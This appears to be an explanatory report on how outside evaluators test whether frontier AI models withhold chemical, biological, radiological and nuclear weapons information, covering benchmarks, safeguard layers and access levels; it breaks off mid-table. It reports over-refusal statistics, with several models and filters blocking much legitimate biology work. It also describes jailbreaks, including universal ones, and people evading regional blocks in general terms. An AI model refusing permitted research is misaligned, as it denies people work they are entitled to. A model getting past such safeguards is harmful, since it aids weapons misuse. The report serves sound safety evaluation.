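# Third-party tests of whether frontier AI models reveal chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons information

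## What these tests examine and who runs them

Governments group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons under one abbreviation, CBRN, because each can kill or contaminate on a scale that ordinary arms cannot. Companies that build the most advanced AI models, known as frontier models, try to stop them from helping anyone make such weapons. A third-party evaluator, a tester from outside the company, checks how well those efforts work. The evaluator sends the model plain and disguised requests and judges whether its answers contain help that the developer meant to withhold. Deliberately trying to make a system fail this way is called red teaming, and an input or conversation that gets a model to give help it should refuse is called a jailbreak.

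### What counts as CBRN information

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) points out that only a tiny fraction of the tens of millions of published biomedical articles bears on matters such as obtaining dangerous pathogens or getting around biosecurity measures. Its benchmark, a fixed set of 542 test prompts, sorts biology by who ought to receive an answer. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts by hand.

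| Set | What it holds | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | The narrow group of highest-risk topics | 249 | No general user |
| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | Research methods with notable potential for misuse | 149 | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | Ordinary biology, and harmless questions close to the boundary | 144 | Everyone |

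The taxonomy covers only the biological domain. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from SecureBio, the non-profit where Marshall and colleagues work, lists the chemical, radiological and nuclear domains as future extensions.

Even within biology, dangerous requests are hard to tell from legitimate ones, because a vaccine laboratory and an attacker can make the same request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples of legitimate work with dangerous material. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on toxic components of snake venom. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology queries and accepted that this would frustrate legitimate users. An update in August 2026 cut the number of biology-related blocks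 by about 85% in the company's own testing. A test that counts only dangerous answers does not measure over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests, so a product that refused everything would get a perfect score.

Developers restrict even material that a determined person could find in journals because they are concerned with uplift, which is how much further someone gets towards a harmful goal with the model than with other available sources. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) sets the threshold of concern at a model that could significantly help people with only a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy a CBRN weapon. Anthropic expects such people to need dozens of queries over weeks or months. On that view, the main danger is reliable help over time, and a single leaked fact matters much less. The company says it is unsure of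 this, because a novice might instead get a usable plan in a short session and carry it out without further help, but it has provisionally set such cases aside.

The size of the uplift in practice is still disputed. In the same 2025 report, Anthropic called the possibility of AI helping individuals acquire such weapons "uncertain and not yet empirically established". Marshall and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which novices attempted virology-related laboratory work with or without models from mid-2025. The trial found no statistically significant overall benefit, but so many participants in both groups failed to finish that it could have missed one, and there were signs that the models helped with individual steps. By August 2026, Anthropic had concluded from its capability assessments that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift. The two findings are compatible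 because the trial measured people's laboratory work with older models, while Anthropic was assessing a much stronger model, which it also sells.

### The layers a request passes

Users interact with a deployed system, which consists of the model and its filters, monitors and account rules, so a request for prohibited help can fail at several points.

The model itself may decline, because its developer trained it to recognise such requests. This trained refusal travels with the model wherever it runs.

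Classifiers are separate AI systems that monitor a model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and block harmful content. Anthropic runs them in real time on inputs and outputs. The user does not always see a refusal when a classifier is triggered. With Fable 5, Anthropic reroutes the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability. A tester who attributes a harmless or mediocre reply to Fable 5 may therefore have graded Opus 5.

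The last layer acts on accounts and works more slowly. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers later, when no user is waiting for a reply, to find jailbreaks that the real-time ones missed. It also pays outside vendors to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks on offer. Accounts can then lose access. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five case studies of researchers using Claude for advanced biology with possible weapons applications, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Anthropic banned the accounts while still uncertain of the scientists' aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The scientists had bypassed the company's regional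 blocks and disguised the purpose of their work.

Anthropic lets some customers use its models without the real-time classifiers after manually checking that they are legitimate organisations and handle information securely.

A test may address one of these layers or all of them, and the choice can change the result considerably. SecureBio ran BioTIER repeatedly over three months and found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost 30% more of the dangerous prompts after Google added refusals to the API, the programming interface through which other software reaches a model. Its willingness to answer the harmless prompts did not change. The earlier score was a fair measure of the model but would have misled readers about the product with the added refusals. In April 2026, SecureBio assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release with the API's biological filter switched off. GPT-5.5 refused fewer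 harmful prompts than its predecessor, GPT-5.4, but the older model's figure included its filters, so the two are not directly comparable. SecureBio drew no conclusion about how the new model would behave in deployment.

Account monitoring is the safeguard that tests are most likely to miss. A tester who sends a few hundred questions in an afternoon can see what the model and its classifiers do, but learns very little about whether anyone would have noticed the account two weeks later.

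### Capability tests and safeguard tests

Capability tests measure what a model knows or can do, while safeguard tests measure whether a model or product withholds harmful help when someone tries to get it. Press reports often treat the two as the same.

Suppose a maths tutoring app is meant to give hints but never finished solutions. To test capability, a tester gives the underlying model a hundred equations and counts the correct solutions. To test the safeguard, the tester poses as a pupil and asks for the finished solution, then asks again while claiming to be the teacher, and counts how often the app provides it. The app could solve all hundred equations in the first test yet refuse every request in the second, or it could provide a solution every time but get the algebra wrong.

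SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 measured capability with the Virology Capabilities Test and refusal with BioTIER. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. The model scored 52.0%, above every human specialist who had taken the test, and refused none of the questions. SecureBio built the test around methods with both good and bad uses and left out overtly hazardous material, so the lack of refusals does not indicate that a safeguard failed. SecureBio said it had not systematically examined how well the safeguards would withstand jailbreaks. The assessment does not show that the model gives away dangerous information about viruses.

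The UK government's institute, AISI, has listed tests of chemical and biological capability separately from tests of safeguards since its first published exercise. Its *Fourth progress report* uses the headings "Chem-Bio" and "Safeguards" for tests it ran in April 2024. In practice the two kinds of test interfere with each other, because evaluators cannot tell whether a model knows an answer it refuses to give. Anthropic's Opus 4 refused over 90% of one SecureBio test on human pathogens, so its score is based on the few questions that remained. Evaluators measuring capability therefore ask for a model with reduced safeguards, which is unsuitable for testing the safeguards themselves.

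Tests justify a worrying conclusion about a product only if they show both that the model has dangerous knowledge and that people can extract it. Neither test measures uplift directly. To measure it, researchers have to compare people working with and without the model, as in the laboratory trial with novices. Such studies are slow and expensive.

### The 2023 exercise

The present arrangements go back in part to a project that Anthropic described in July 2023 in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*. Its findings concern models far weaker than today's. Anthropic reported spending more than 150 hours over six months with biosecurity experts who probed its model for harmful biological information. They first defined what kind of information would be dangerous, and how accurate and frequent it would have to be, since causing harm usually requires many correct pieces of information. The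 experts then learned to converse with the model and to jailbreak it. They used a secure interface without the public product's monitoring and enforcement tools, so the exercise was weak evidence of what an ordinary user could have obtained.

Anthropic reported that the model could sometimes produce accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge. This was rare in most of the areas studied but more frequent in others, and larger models did better. The company thought the added danger was probably small at the time but growing fast, and might become real within two to three years. It also found that changes in training reduced harmful outputs and that classifiers made it harder to collect the chain of answers an attacker would need. It used both in its public model.

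Outsiders could not check most of this because Anthropic withheld the details as highly sensitive. The experts came from outside the company, but Anthropic designed the project and reported on it. In its post, Anthropic called for new, impartial third parties to carry out national security evaluations, with safeguards for handling sensitive material.

### Who tests, who pays and what they can see

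Several sorts of organisation now do this work, and the money and the access differ for each.

**Government institutes.** The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and tests leading models before release. AISI says it receives £66 million a year in public funding, which also covers its work on cyber attacks, loss of control and other risks besides CBRN. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says that Anthropic and OpenAI supplied non-public tooling and details of their safeguards, a form of what testers call grey-box access. The collaboration is voluntary, so the developers decide how much to share. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that, with this kind of access, AISI has found universal jailbreaks, which work across many prohibited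 requests without redesign, in every system it tested.

Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Congress funds CAISI, at a much lower level. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts its funding at $11.0 million and sets out a request for $28.0 million for fiscal year 2027, partly for work on chemical and biological threats. CAISI buys some of its expertise from outside, and Signature Science (2025), a private firm, announced its selection to develop chemical and biological benchmarks for the centre under an agreement worth up to $3 million.

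In May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The announcement also says that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings. A company's statement that CAISI tested its model therefore does not show that anyone tested the safeguards, and the public may never see the result. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

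**Non-profits.** SecureBio is the main example in biology, and nearly every party with an interest in its results helps fund it. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) lists a multi-year grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, grants from the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), evaluations licensed to AI developers, and a contract with CAISI. The European Union also pays SecureBio, as part of a consortium led by the non-profit FAR.AI that will monitor CBRN risks for the European Commission's AI Office (SecureBio, 2026). Developers commonly pay for assessments of their own models, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5. These payments don't show that SecureBio softened a finding, and its GPT-5.5 assessment is critical in places.

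SecureBio's access to models varies by project. It had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for one week, during which three of its scientists spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with them. For its public tracker of refusals, it tests models that have already been released.

When **firms work under contract to developers**, the developer pays, chooses the scope and decides what the firm may see, which can be more than any other outsider sees. Often the only public account of the work is a paragraph in a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards at release. Some of the work is advice rather than testing. Anthropic, for example, consulted SecureBio and the professional services firm Deloitte on how an attacker might use a model. Contractors can also receive money from shared funds. The AI Safety Fund, which leading developers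 and philanthropies set up in 2023 with more than $10 million, supports both SecureBio and the company Nemesys Insights, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

**Security firms** run some of these tests through public access. They pay for the same access as any customer, usually because they sell red teaming or protective filters to businesses. A published failure also advertises their services, which is a reason to check closely how they graded it. But they need nobody's permission to test or publish, and they test the product with its defences switched on, as an attacker would. They see less of how the product works than other testers do. An error message may show that a filter was triggered, but often they get only a refusal or a bland answer, with no sign of which layer produced it.

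## Choosing the questions

Testers must first decide which requests a safe model should refuse, and much of the result depends on that choice. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on two kinds of biology prompt. The model refused 96% of the prompts that openly sought a harmful result, but only 17% of those that described research on proteins from dangerous organisms. Testing only the openly harmful prompts would therefore have made the model look much safer than testing only the research prompts, assuming that a safe model should refuse such research at all.

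### Who draws the line

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in June 2026, starts by saying that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them across models. Benchmark writers therefore draw their own line between acceptable and dangerous information, and they have relied on quite different authorities to do so.

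Marshall and colleagues relied on specialists' judgement for BioTIER. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, took its subject areas from US statutes and international treaties. Weidener and colleagues used official lists and a protein database. They classed a prompt as dual-use, meaning open to both good and bad ends, if its protein has a toxin label or comes from an organism that the US government controls or that requires the highest level of laboratory containment. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) adapted the legitimate tasks in *BioSecBench-Refusal* from published papers, reasoning that a model that refuses such work is stricter than the journals that published it.

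These authorities can contradict each other. Designing a protein that attaches to a toxin is a normal step in antivenom research. RefusalBench's rules can place such a task in the dual-use tier, where the main measure counts a refusal as correct. BioSecBench-Refusal lists a similar task as legitimate and treats a refusal as hindering research. A model that always refuses such tasks would therefore look better on RefusalBench and worse on BioSecBench-Refusal.

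Which prompts a model should refuse also depends on who its users are. Under SecureBio's policy for the general public, a model gets full marks if it refuses all 398 prompts in BioTIER's two restricted sets and answers all 144 harmless ones. But SecureBio would let verified virologists have answers to 149 of the restricted prompts, those on dual-use research. On a platform for those users, the same model would answer only 144 of the 293 prompts it should answer, or 49%.

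Wintermute and colleagues sensibly conclude that no single refusal profile is correct, and that an open consumer assistant and a controlled scientific platform need different standards. Anyone commissioning a test should therefore write down who the model's intended users are before looking at any prompts.

### BioTIER

BioTIER is the most carefully documented attempt to draw the line in biology. Marshall and colleagues developed its taxonomy with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the research organisation RAND, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund and specialists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They split each of the three sets into themes, and the themes into categories, to see which parts of the subject still lacked prompts. Experts reviewed every prompt in three rounds, and a prompt entered the benchmark only by consensus. The team then used language models to look for gaps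 in coverage, and the experts wrote more prompts to fill them.

AI companies and philanthropic funders helped to cover the development costs. Marshall and colleagues state that no funder had a role in the taxonomy, the prompts or the analysis. Most of the models scored badly, so a bias in the industry's favour seems unlikely.

Ten of the harmless set's 24 themes lie close to the boundary with dangerous material. They cover general or widely known information about subjects such as virology, biosafety and the existence of biological weapons, and a crude filter will wrongly block some of these prompts. However, the harmless prompts tend to be shorter and more conceptual than the dangerous ones, so a model could earn part of its score by recognising a prompt's style rather than judging its content.

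Marshall and colleagues gave every prompt to 52 models from ten developers, ten times each, as a plain request with no jailbreak. On the 398 restricted prompts, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Results varied much less on the harmless prompts, and most models answered more than 98% of them. The exceptions were mainly Anthropic's most heavily guarded models. Sonnet 4.6, which refused the most restricted prompts, also refused the most harmless ones, answering only 76.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%. Both models' mistaken refusals clustered in themes near the boundary between harmless and restricted prompts.

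Making a model safer does not always make it much less useful. The refusals that Google added to Gemini 3.1 Pro barely reduced its usefulness on the harmless prompts.

A model's developer is a poor predictor of how often the model refuses. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company as Sonnet 4.6, refused only 41.1% of the restricted prompts. Developers also seem to disagree about what is dangerous. Only ten of the 398 prompts drew a refusal from every model in at least seven of ten attempts.

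The weakest results came largely from older, smaller and open-weight models (those whose developers publish the trained parameters, so that anyone can run them). The best open-weight model refused 47.1%. Marshall and colleagues also tested how much more a person could get by using several models. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 restricted prompts, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. One company's strictness therefore does little to stop someone who is free to use another company's model, provided the other model's answers are accurate. BioTIER's graders recorded whether an answer supplied the substance of what the user wanted but did not check its accuracy, so Marshall and colleagues treat the score as an upper limit on access to information. They leave jailbreaks, longer conversations and other languages for later work.

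BioTIER scores also go out of date quickly, so a score is of little use without the date of the test. Besides Gemini, the team retested three other models in July 2026, within weeks of first testing them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 15 percentage points lower on the restricted prompts and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 12 points lower, while Claude Opus 4.8's score barely changed.

Developers now run the benchmark on their own models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates of 62.9% on the highest-risk set and 67.3% on the dual-use research set. Beam refused a smaller share of the highest-risk requests, although SecureBio's ranking of the dangers calls for refusing more of them. The gap is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign in the separate rates that Beam treats the worst requests more strictly than merely sensitive ones, which a combined rate of about 65% would have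 hidden.

### Why a test needs harmless questions

RefusalBench contains something close to a real example of a model that scores well by refusing everything. Weidener and colleagues wrote 141 prompts in 47 bundles of three. The prompts in each bundle set the same protein-design task for different proteins: an ordinary human one (the benign tier), one from a fairly dangerous organism (borderline) and one that falls under the dual-use rules. The team checked that prompt length did not differ significantly between the tiers and that no technical vocabulary revealed a prompt's tier. They put each prompt to each of 19 models five times.

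Strict refusal, which covers declining outright and deflecting to another task, ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi also refused 91.5% of the benign prompts, so its strict refusal rate alone is not enough to rank it as the safest of the 19 models.

To capture the difference, Weidener and colleagues use a statistic called Youden's J. They take the share of dual-use prompts that a model refuses and subtract the share of benign prompts that it refuses:

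J = dual-use refusal rate − benign refusal rate

A model scores 0 if it refuses every prompt (1 − 1) or answers every prompt (0 − 0), and a model that refuses at random also scores 0 on average. To approach 1, a model must distinguish between the two kinds of prompt.

| Model | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | All prompts refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.038 |
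| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 90.9% | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100.0% | 75.0% | 0.667 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.787 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.132 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.004 |

Grok 4.20 has the highest J of all 19 models but ranks seventh by overall refusal. Between versions 4.6 and 4.7 of Claude, refusal of benign prompts more than doubled while refusal of dual-use prompts stayed at 100%. Testing only dual-use prompts would have missed this change, and reporting overall refusal would have made it look like an improvement.

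J still depends on what the tester counts as dangerous. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 control prompts that any well-behaved model should refuse. Eight of the 19 models refused at least 95% of them, and three refused almost none. Replacing the dual-use tier with these controls in the formula raises Gemini 3.1 Pro's J from 0.132 to 0.922 and moves the model from eighth place to second.

Matching can also show what a safeguard reacts to. Anthropic's models refused 10.1% of the benign prompts about predicting a protein's structure and 83.6% of those about designing enzymes. Both sets of prompts were about harmless human proteins, so the organism cannot explain the gap, but the kind of task probably does.

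Some researchers add whatever harmless questions are convenient, which is easier than matching them to the harmful ones. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) takes its benign prompts from five general collections to distinguish better refusal of harmful requests from a general increase in refusals. This approach would expose a model that refused everything, but it might well miss one that refuses all toxicology questions. Knight and colleagues point out that general over-refusal sets concentrate on topics such as discrimination, violence and fraud. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page describes an earlier test that set harmless prompts beside unsafe lookalikes. The page now marks that test as saturated, which means that models have become too good at it for the scores to separate them.

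### Pairs in FORTRESS

For FORTRESS, experienced red teamers wrote 500 public prompts in March and April 2025, disguising the requests to get past a model's refusals. They also wrote a benign prompt on a similar topic for each one. They tried their drafts on models from several developers in roughly equal shares so that the finished set would not be tailored to one company's weaknesses.

Knight and colleagues then tested 26 models and reported an average risk score. Each adversarial prompt comes with four to seven yes-or-no questions about harmful content in the model's answer, and the score is the average percentage of "yes" verdicts. A score of 14 therefore does not mean that 14% of the attempts succeeded.

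Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score, 14.09, but refused the most benign prompts, 21.8%. DeepSeek-R1 had a much higher risk score, 78.05, and refused almost none of the benign prompts. OpenAI's o1 had a risk score of 21.69 and refused 5.2% of them, a balance many buyers would prefer to either of the others. Without the benign prompts, the test would have shown only that o1 had a worse risk score than Claude.

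Pairing protects against blanket refusal only if the scoring rules let it. Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard now uses more than 1,010 adversarial prompts, counting both public and private ones. When a provider's filter blocks an adversarial prompt, the model gets a harm score of zero for it. When the filter blocks a benign prompt, Scale AI does not count a refusal. A filter that blocked every prompt would thus have no recorded risk and no recorded over-refusal. This is a serious flaw for comparing deployed systems, because filters now do much of the refusing. The leaderboard's risk scores for recent models, such as 13.43 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 15.60 for Claude Fable 5.2, may be sound as measures of what gets through. Its over-refusal scores say little about the experience of a legitimate chemist whose questions never reach the model. (The margins of error on those two risk scores overlap,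 so they don't establish which model is safer, either.)

### When the question set builds in the finding

Wintermute and colleagues did count the blocks. Their benchmark tests agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps with files and software tools. They tested 16 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. Fourteen specialists wrote 61 Routine tasks, adapted from published research, and 46 Red-Team tasks, which look like research but conceal a hazard that only analysis of the supplied data reveals.

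The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the Routine tasks, which were legitimate work, and between 1% and 62% of the Red-Team tasks, which concealed hazards. Nearly all the combinations refused Routine tasks more often than Red-Team tasks. Most refusals came from the provider's filter before the model started reasoning. For example, GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the Routine tasks, and the model declined another 4%.

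The safeguards seem to block legitimate requests and allow dangerous ones, but this is partly because of how the tasks were written. The Routine tasks are full of words that filters look for, while the specialists wrote the Red-Team tasks to avoid such words, so a filter that reacts to vocabulary was bound to do badly. The results show convincingly that such filters can miss a well-concealed danger and hinder legitimate research. They don't measure how often filters get it wrong in everyday use, where most dangerous requests may be much less subtle.

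Wintermute and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between the refusal rates for the two groups of tasks across the 16 combinations. They take this as a sign that surface wording triggers refusals in both groups. That may be right, but the same correlation would appear if some providers were stricter than others about everything.

The team behind the benchmark also has a stake in the matter. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports that Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, a co-author, described his daily experience of using frontier AI for bioengineering as "one of frustration". A buyer would benefit from having questions written by both people who use these models for research, who are well placed to spot over-refusal, and biosecurity specialists, who are well placed to spot leaks.

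### Which weapons the questions cover

Most of the public work concerns biology. The table leaves out the FORTRESS prompts about explosives and other crimes, and counts only prompts with a published category.

| Question set | Subject | Prompts a safe model should refuse | Harmless or legitimate prompts | Who can read them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER | Biology | 398 | 144 | Approved developers and researchers |
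| RefusalBench | Protein design | 47 dual-use and 15 controls | 47, plus 47 borderline | Anyone, except for the 15 controls |
| BioSecBench-Refusal | Biology tasks for agents | 46 | 61 | Two tasks are public |
| FORTRESS, public CBRN prompts | Chemical (37), biological (30), radiological and nuclear (47) | Up to 114 | One for each adversarial prompt | Anyone |

A prompt in FORTRESS can belong to several categories, so 114 is a maximum. That is less than a quarter of the 500 public prompts, so an overall FORTRESS score mostly reflects fraud, terrorism, explosives and other subjects. Someone interested in chemical weapons needs the score for the 37 chemical prompts, and a single prompt can change that score by up to 2.7 points. Knight and colleagues warn that coverage of narrow areas is thin and that their red teamers lacked a specialist's deep technical knowledge.

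Few question sets go beyond biology. For *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025), the security firm Enkrypt AI generated 200 prompts, 50 for each of the four CBRN domains, to fill gaps in existing sets. SecureBio plans to extend BioTIER beyond biology but has not yet done so. Work towards common standards also focuses on biology. GovAI's report is about biological misuse, and the working group that the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative has set up with Concordia AI brings together experts from China, the European Union, the UK and the US to improve tests of biological capability. A good result on biology is weak evidence about chemistry, since a developer may have trained its refusals and filters on one subject much more than on the other.

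Even within biology, a large question set can be narrow. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, present 1,010 prompts, all on bacterial threats. Their set goes beyond laboratory science because much of what an attacker would need to do is not biological, and their graders included people who study covert operations as well as microbiologists. They also object to the common practice of replacing notorious pathogens with milder ones. Although this makes a question set safer to circulate, a model's ability with the milder pathogen may not carry over, because the published literature on a notorious pathogen has less about laboratory handling and more about its history as a weapon. Question sets can also be limited in language. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) extends the paired format to Korean and adapts prompts to local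 circumstances, but BioTIER has not yet been tested in other languages.

Public tests can cover only the unclassified part of nuclear weapons knowledge, and adding more prompts would not change that. FORTRESS, for example, is confined to unclassified information and has a single set of 47 prompts for nuclear and radiological weapons. Some of the knowledge that separates a dangerous nuclear answer from a harmless one is secret, so an evaluator without a security clearance may not know which questions matter and cannot reliably tell whether a confident answer is right. Writing down a good question could itself disclose something secret. Tests that draw on classified knowledge therefore have to take place inside government or under its supervision, as CAISI's agreements with developers allow, and outsiders will probably not see the questions.

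### Keeping the questions secret

Evaluators have two good reasons to keep their prompts secret. A list of the questions that experts consider most dangerous is a guide for anyone with bad intentions. Published prompts can also end up in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination. The model may then learn to refuse those prompts while being just as likely as before to answer similar ones.

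Benchmark creators differ in how much they disclose. Knight and colleagues published 500 prompts after weighing the risk and informing the developers whose models they had tested, and they kept others private. SecureBio gives BioTIER only to developers and verified researchers who apply for it. Ackerman and colleagues withheld even the name of the model they tested, because it had refused so few prompts that they thought naming it might help an attacker.

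The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer running FORTRESS on its own model with and without a system message, the standing instructions that its service adds to every conversation. The message raised the safety score from 58.4 to 67.0. Because the FORTRESS questions are public, anyone with access to the model can repeat that comparison. The scores are not directly comparable with those on Scale AI's leaderboard, though, because the developer used one AI judge and Scale AI uses a panel of three.

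Keeping test prompts secret makes the results harder for outsiders to check. One theme in BioTIER, which Marshall and colleagues identify only as CA-1, accounts for 42–45% of the restricted prompts that the four strictest models wrongly answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it. Marshall and colleagues call this a blind spot across the industry, and they may well be right. But the developers may have considered the theme and decided that it was not dangerous enough to block. Outsiders would have to read the prompts to judge, and Marshall and colleagues have good reason not to publish them.

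Weidener and colleagues withheld their 15 control prompts but published a hash of each one, a short string computed from the text. Nobody can feasibly work out the prompt from its hash. Anyone who later receives the prompt through an approved channel can use the hash to confirm that it is the one used in the test, but not to judge whether it was a good question.

Marshall and colleagues have a hold-out set of extra prompts that they have not circulated. If a developer trains on the prompts it has received, its model should do noticeably better on those than on the held-out ones. Scale AI could make the same comparison with its public and private prompts, but its leaderboard combines them into a single score, so readers cannot see whether newer models have an advantage on the public ones.

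For a commissioned test, the simplest remedy is to let a specialist who works for neither the evaluator nor the developer read all the prompts in confidence. The evaluator can still publish the number of prompts in each category, who wrote them, and how often the reviewers disagreed about what a safe model should do. The rate of disagreement is especially useful, but it isn't visible in BioTIER because prompts are admitted only by consensus.

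## Getting access and fixing what is tested

An evaluator's access to a model limits what a test can establish. The deepest access is not always the most useful, so anyone commissioning a test should decide what they want to know before negotiating access.

### Four levels of access

| Access | What the tester works with | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | The app or website, through an ordinary account | Whether a user can get prohibited help today | Which layer refused, and what the model knows |
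| Public API | The programming interface, with the tester's own software and instructions | How often attempts succeed over many repeated trials | How the app behaves, since its instructions and filters may differ |
| Grey-box | The product, plus feedback on which layer blocked each request | Whether the product relies heavily on one layer | What the model knows about subjects that some layer always blocks |
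| Safeguards removed | The model without its filters or trained refusals | What the model knows and can do | Whether anyone could get this from the product |

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains why public access is a poor basis for capability tests. Refusals can hide what a model knows, and limits on how many requests a customer may send can leave too few results for sound statistics. Testers who must wait for the release also cannot warn anyone before it. For a safeguard test, though, the public product is the right thing to test, and the developer has had no chance to prepare a special version.

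One dangerous answer in such a test proves that the product can fail, but a hundred refusals are much weaker evidence that it is safe. Testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and Charnock and colleagues note that sending requests and reading the answers has proved an unreliable way to find jailbreaks.

Grey-box access makes refusals more informative. Suppose a product refuses all of 100 dangerous requests. A tester with a customer account would learn little beyond the number of refusals. Feedback from the developer might show that a classifier stopped 95 of the requests and the model declined the other five. If the developer then lets the tester switch off the classifier, and the model answers 80 of the 95, the product depends mostly on the classifier, and an attacker who got past it would get answers to 80 of the 100 requests.

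Some developers can supply a "helpful-only" model, a version without the training that makes it refuse. Evaluators use it to estimate the most the model could do for an attacker, and compare it with the normal version to estimate how much protection the safeguards add. Access to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, also helps because evaluators can often tell from it whether the model lacks information or is withholding it.

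White-box access goes beyond these levels and gives evaluators a full view of the model's internal workings and its classifiers. It can reveal dangerous abilities that evaluators would miss by only sending requests, but outside evaluators rarely get it.

### Recording the configuration

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) point out in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that one model can be used in many systems with quite different risks. Testing the bare model is therefore not the same as testing the product. A good result for a chat app is also weak evidence about the same model in another company's software, which may have different instructions and weaker filters.

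A test report should identify the system precisely enough for someone else to test the same one. It should give the exact model version as well as the product's name, since developers change the system behind a name, as Google did with Gemini 3.1 Pro. It should also give the dates of the first and last requests. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change a great deal during a four-week evaluation. For tests before release, the developer should also confirm whether it released the version tested.

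The record should also include the system prompt (or system message), since adding one raised Palmyra x6's safety score on FORTRESS. An evaluator who can read the prompt can also tell whether a model failed to answer because it lacked the knowledge or because it was instructed not to.

Many models have a setting that controls how much they reason before answering. A model that reasons for longer may be more capable, and may be better or worse at spotting a disguised request, so results at different settings are not interchangeable. The same applies to settings that control how much answers vary between attempts.

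The record should list the active filters, because a difference in filters made SecureBio's figures for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 hard to compare. If a product passes blocked requests to a different model, as Claude Fable 5 does, the record should also show which model produced each answer.

Testers can easily overlook the type of account they use. Anthropic exempts some organisations it has vetted from its real-time classifiers, so a tester using such an organisation's account would be measuring a service the public cannot get.

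A report can specify what was tested in a sentence or two. "Product X gives out bioweapons information" is a much weaker claim than "Between 3 and 5 November, version 2.1 of X answered 12 of 200 requests in the public app, with default settings, through a new paid account." Someone can check the second claim, provided version 2.1 still exists. Charnock and colleagues therefore want evaluators to keep access to a version after the developer has replaced it. Without that access, a developer can answer any awkward result by saying it has since updated the model, and nobody can show otherwise.

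### The RUSI framework

Deeper access exposes a developer's secrets and may expose dangerous capabilities. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, set up a taskforce on this problem, and Hurel and colleagues published its report in May 2026. They drew on 39 experts, mainly through three online workshops between October and December 2025. The participants came from AI developers, evaluation organisations, cybersecurity, government and civil society, and included the computer scientist Dawn Song and the AI governance researcher Robert Trager. Google supported the project, but the report does not necessarily represent its views.

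The taskforce named seven security risks and proposed technical, procedural and contractual controls. It assigned some of these to the developer and made most of the others a joint responsibility.

| Risk | What could happen | Some of the proposed controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone copies the model or trains a replica on its answers | Test environments that block exports; logging of sessions |
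| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about how the developer built the model to build a similar one | Interfaces limited to the agreed test |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model itself | No separate entry |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone gets past the safeguards | Time-limited testing; agreed procedures for disclosure |
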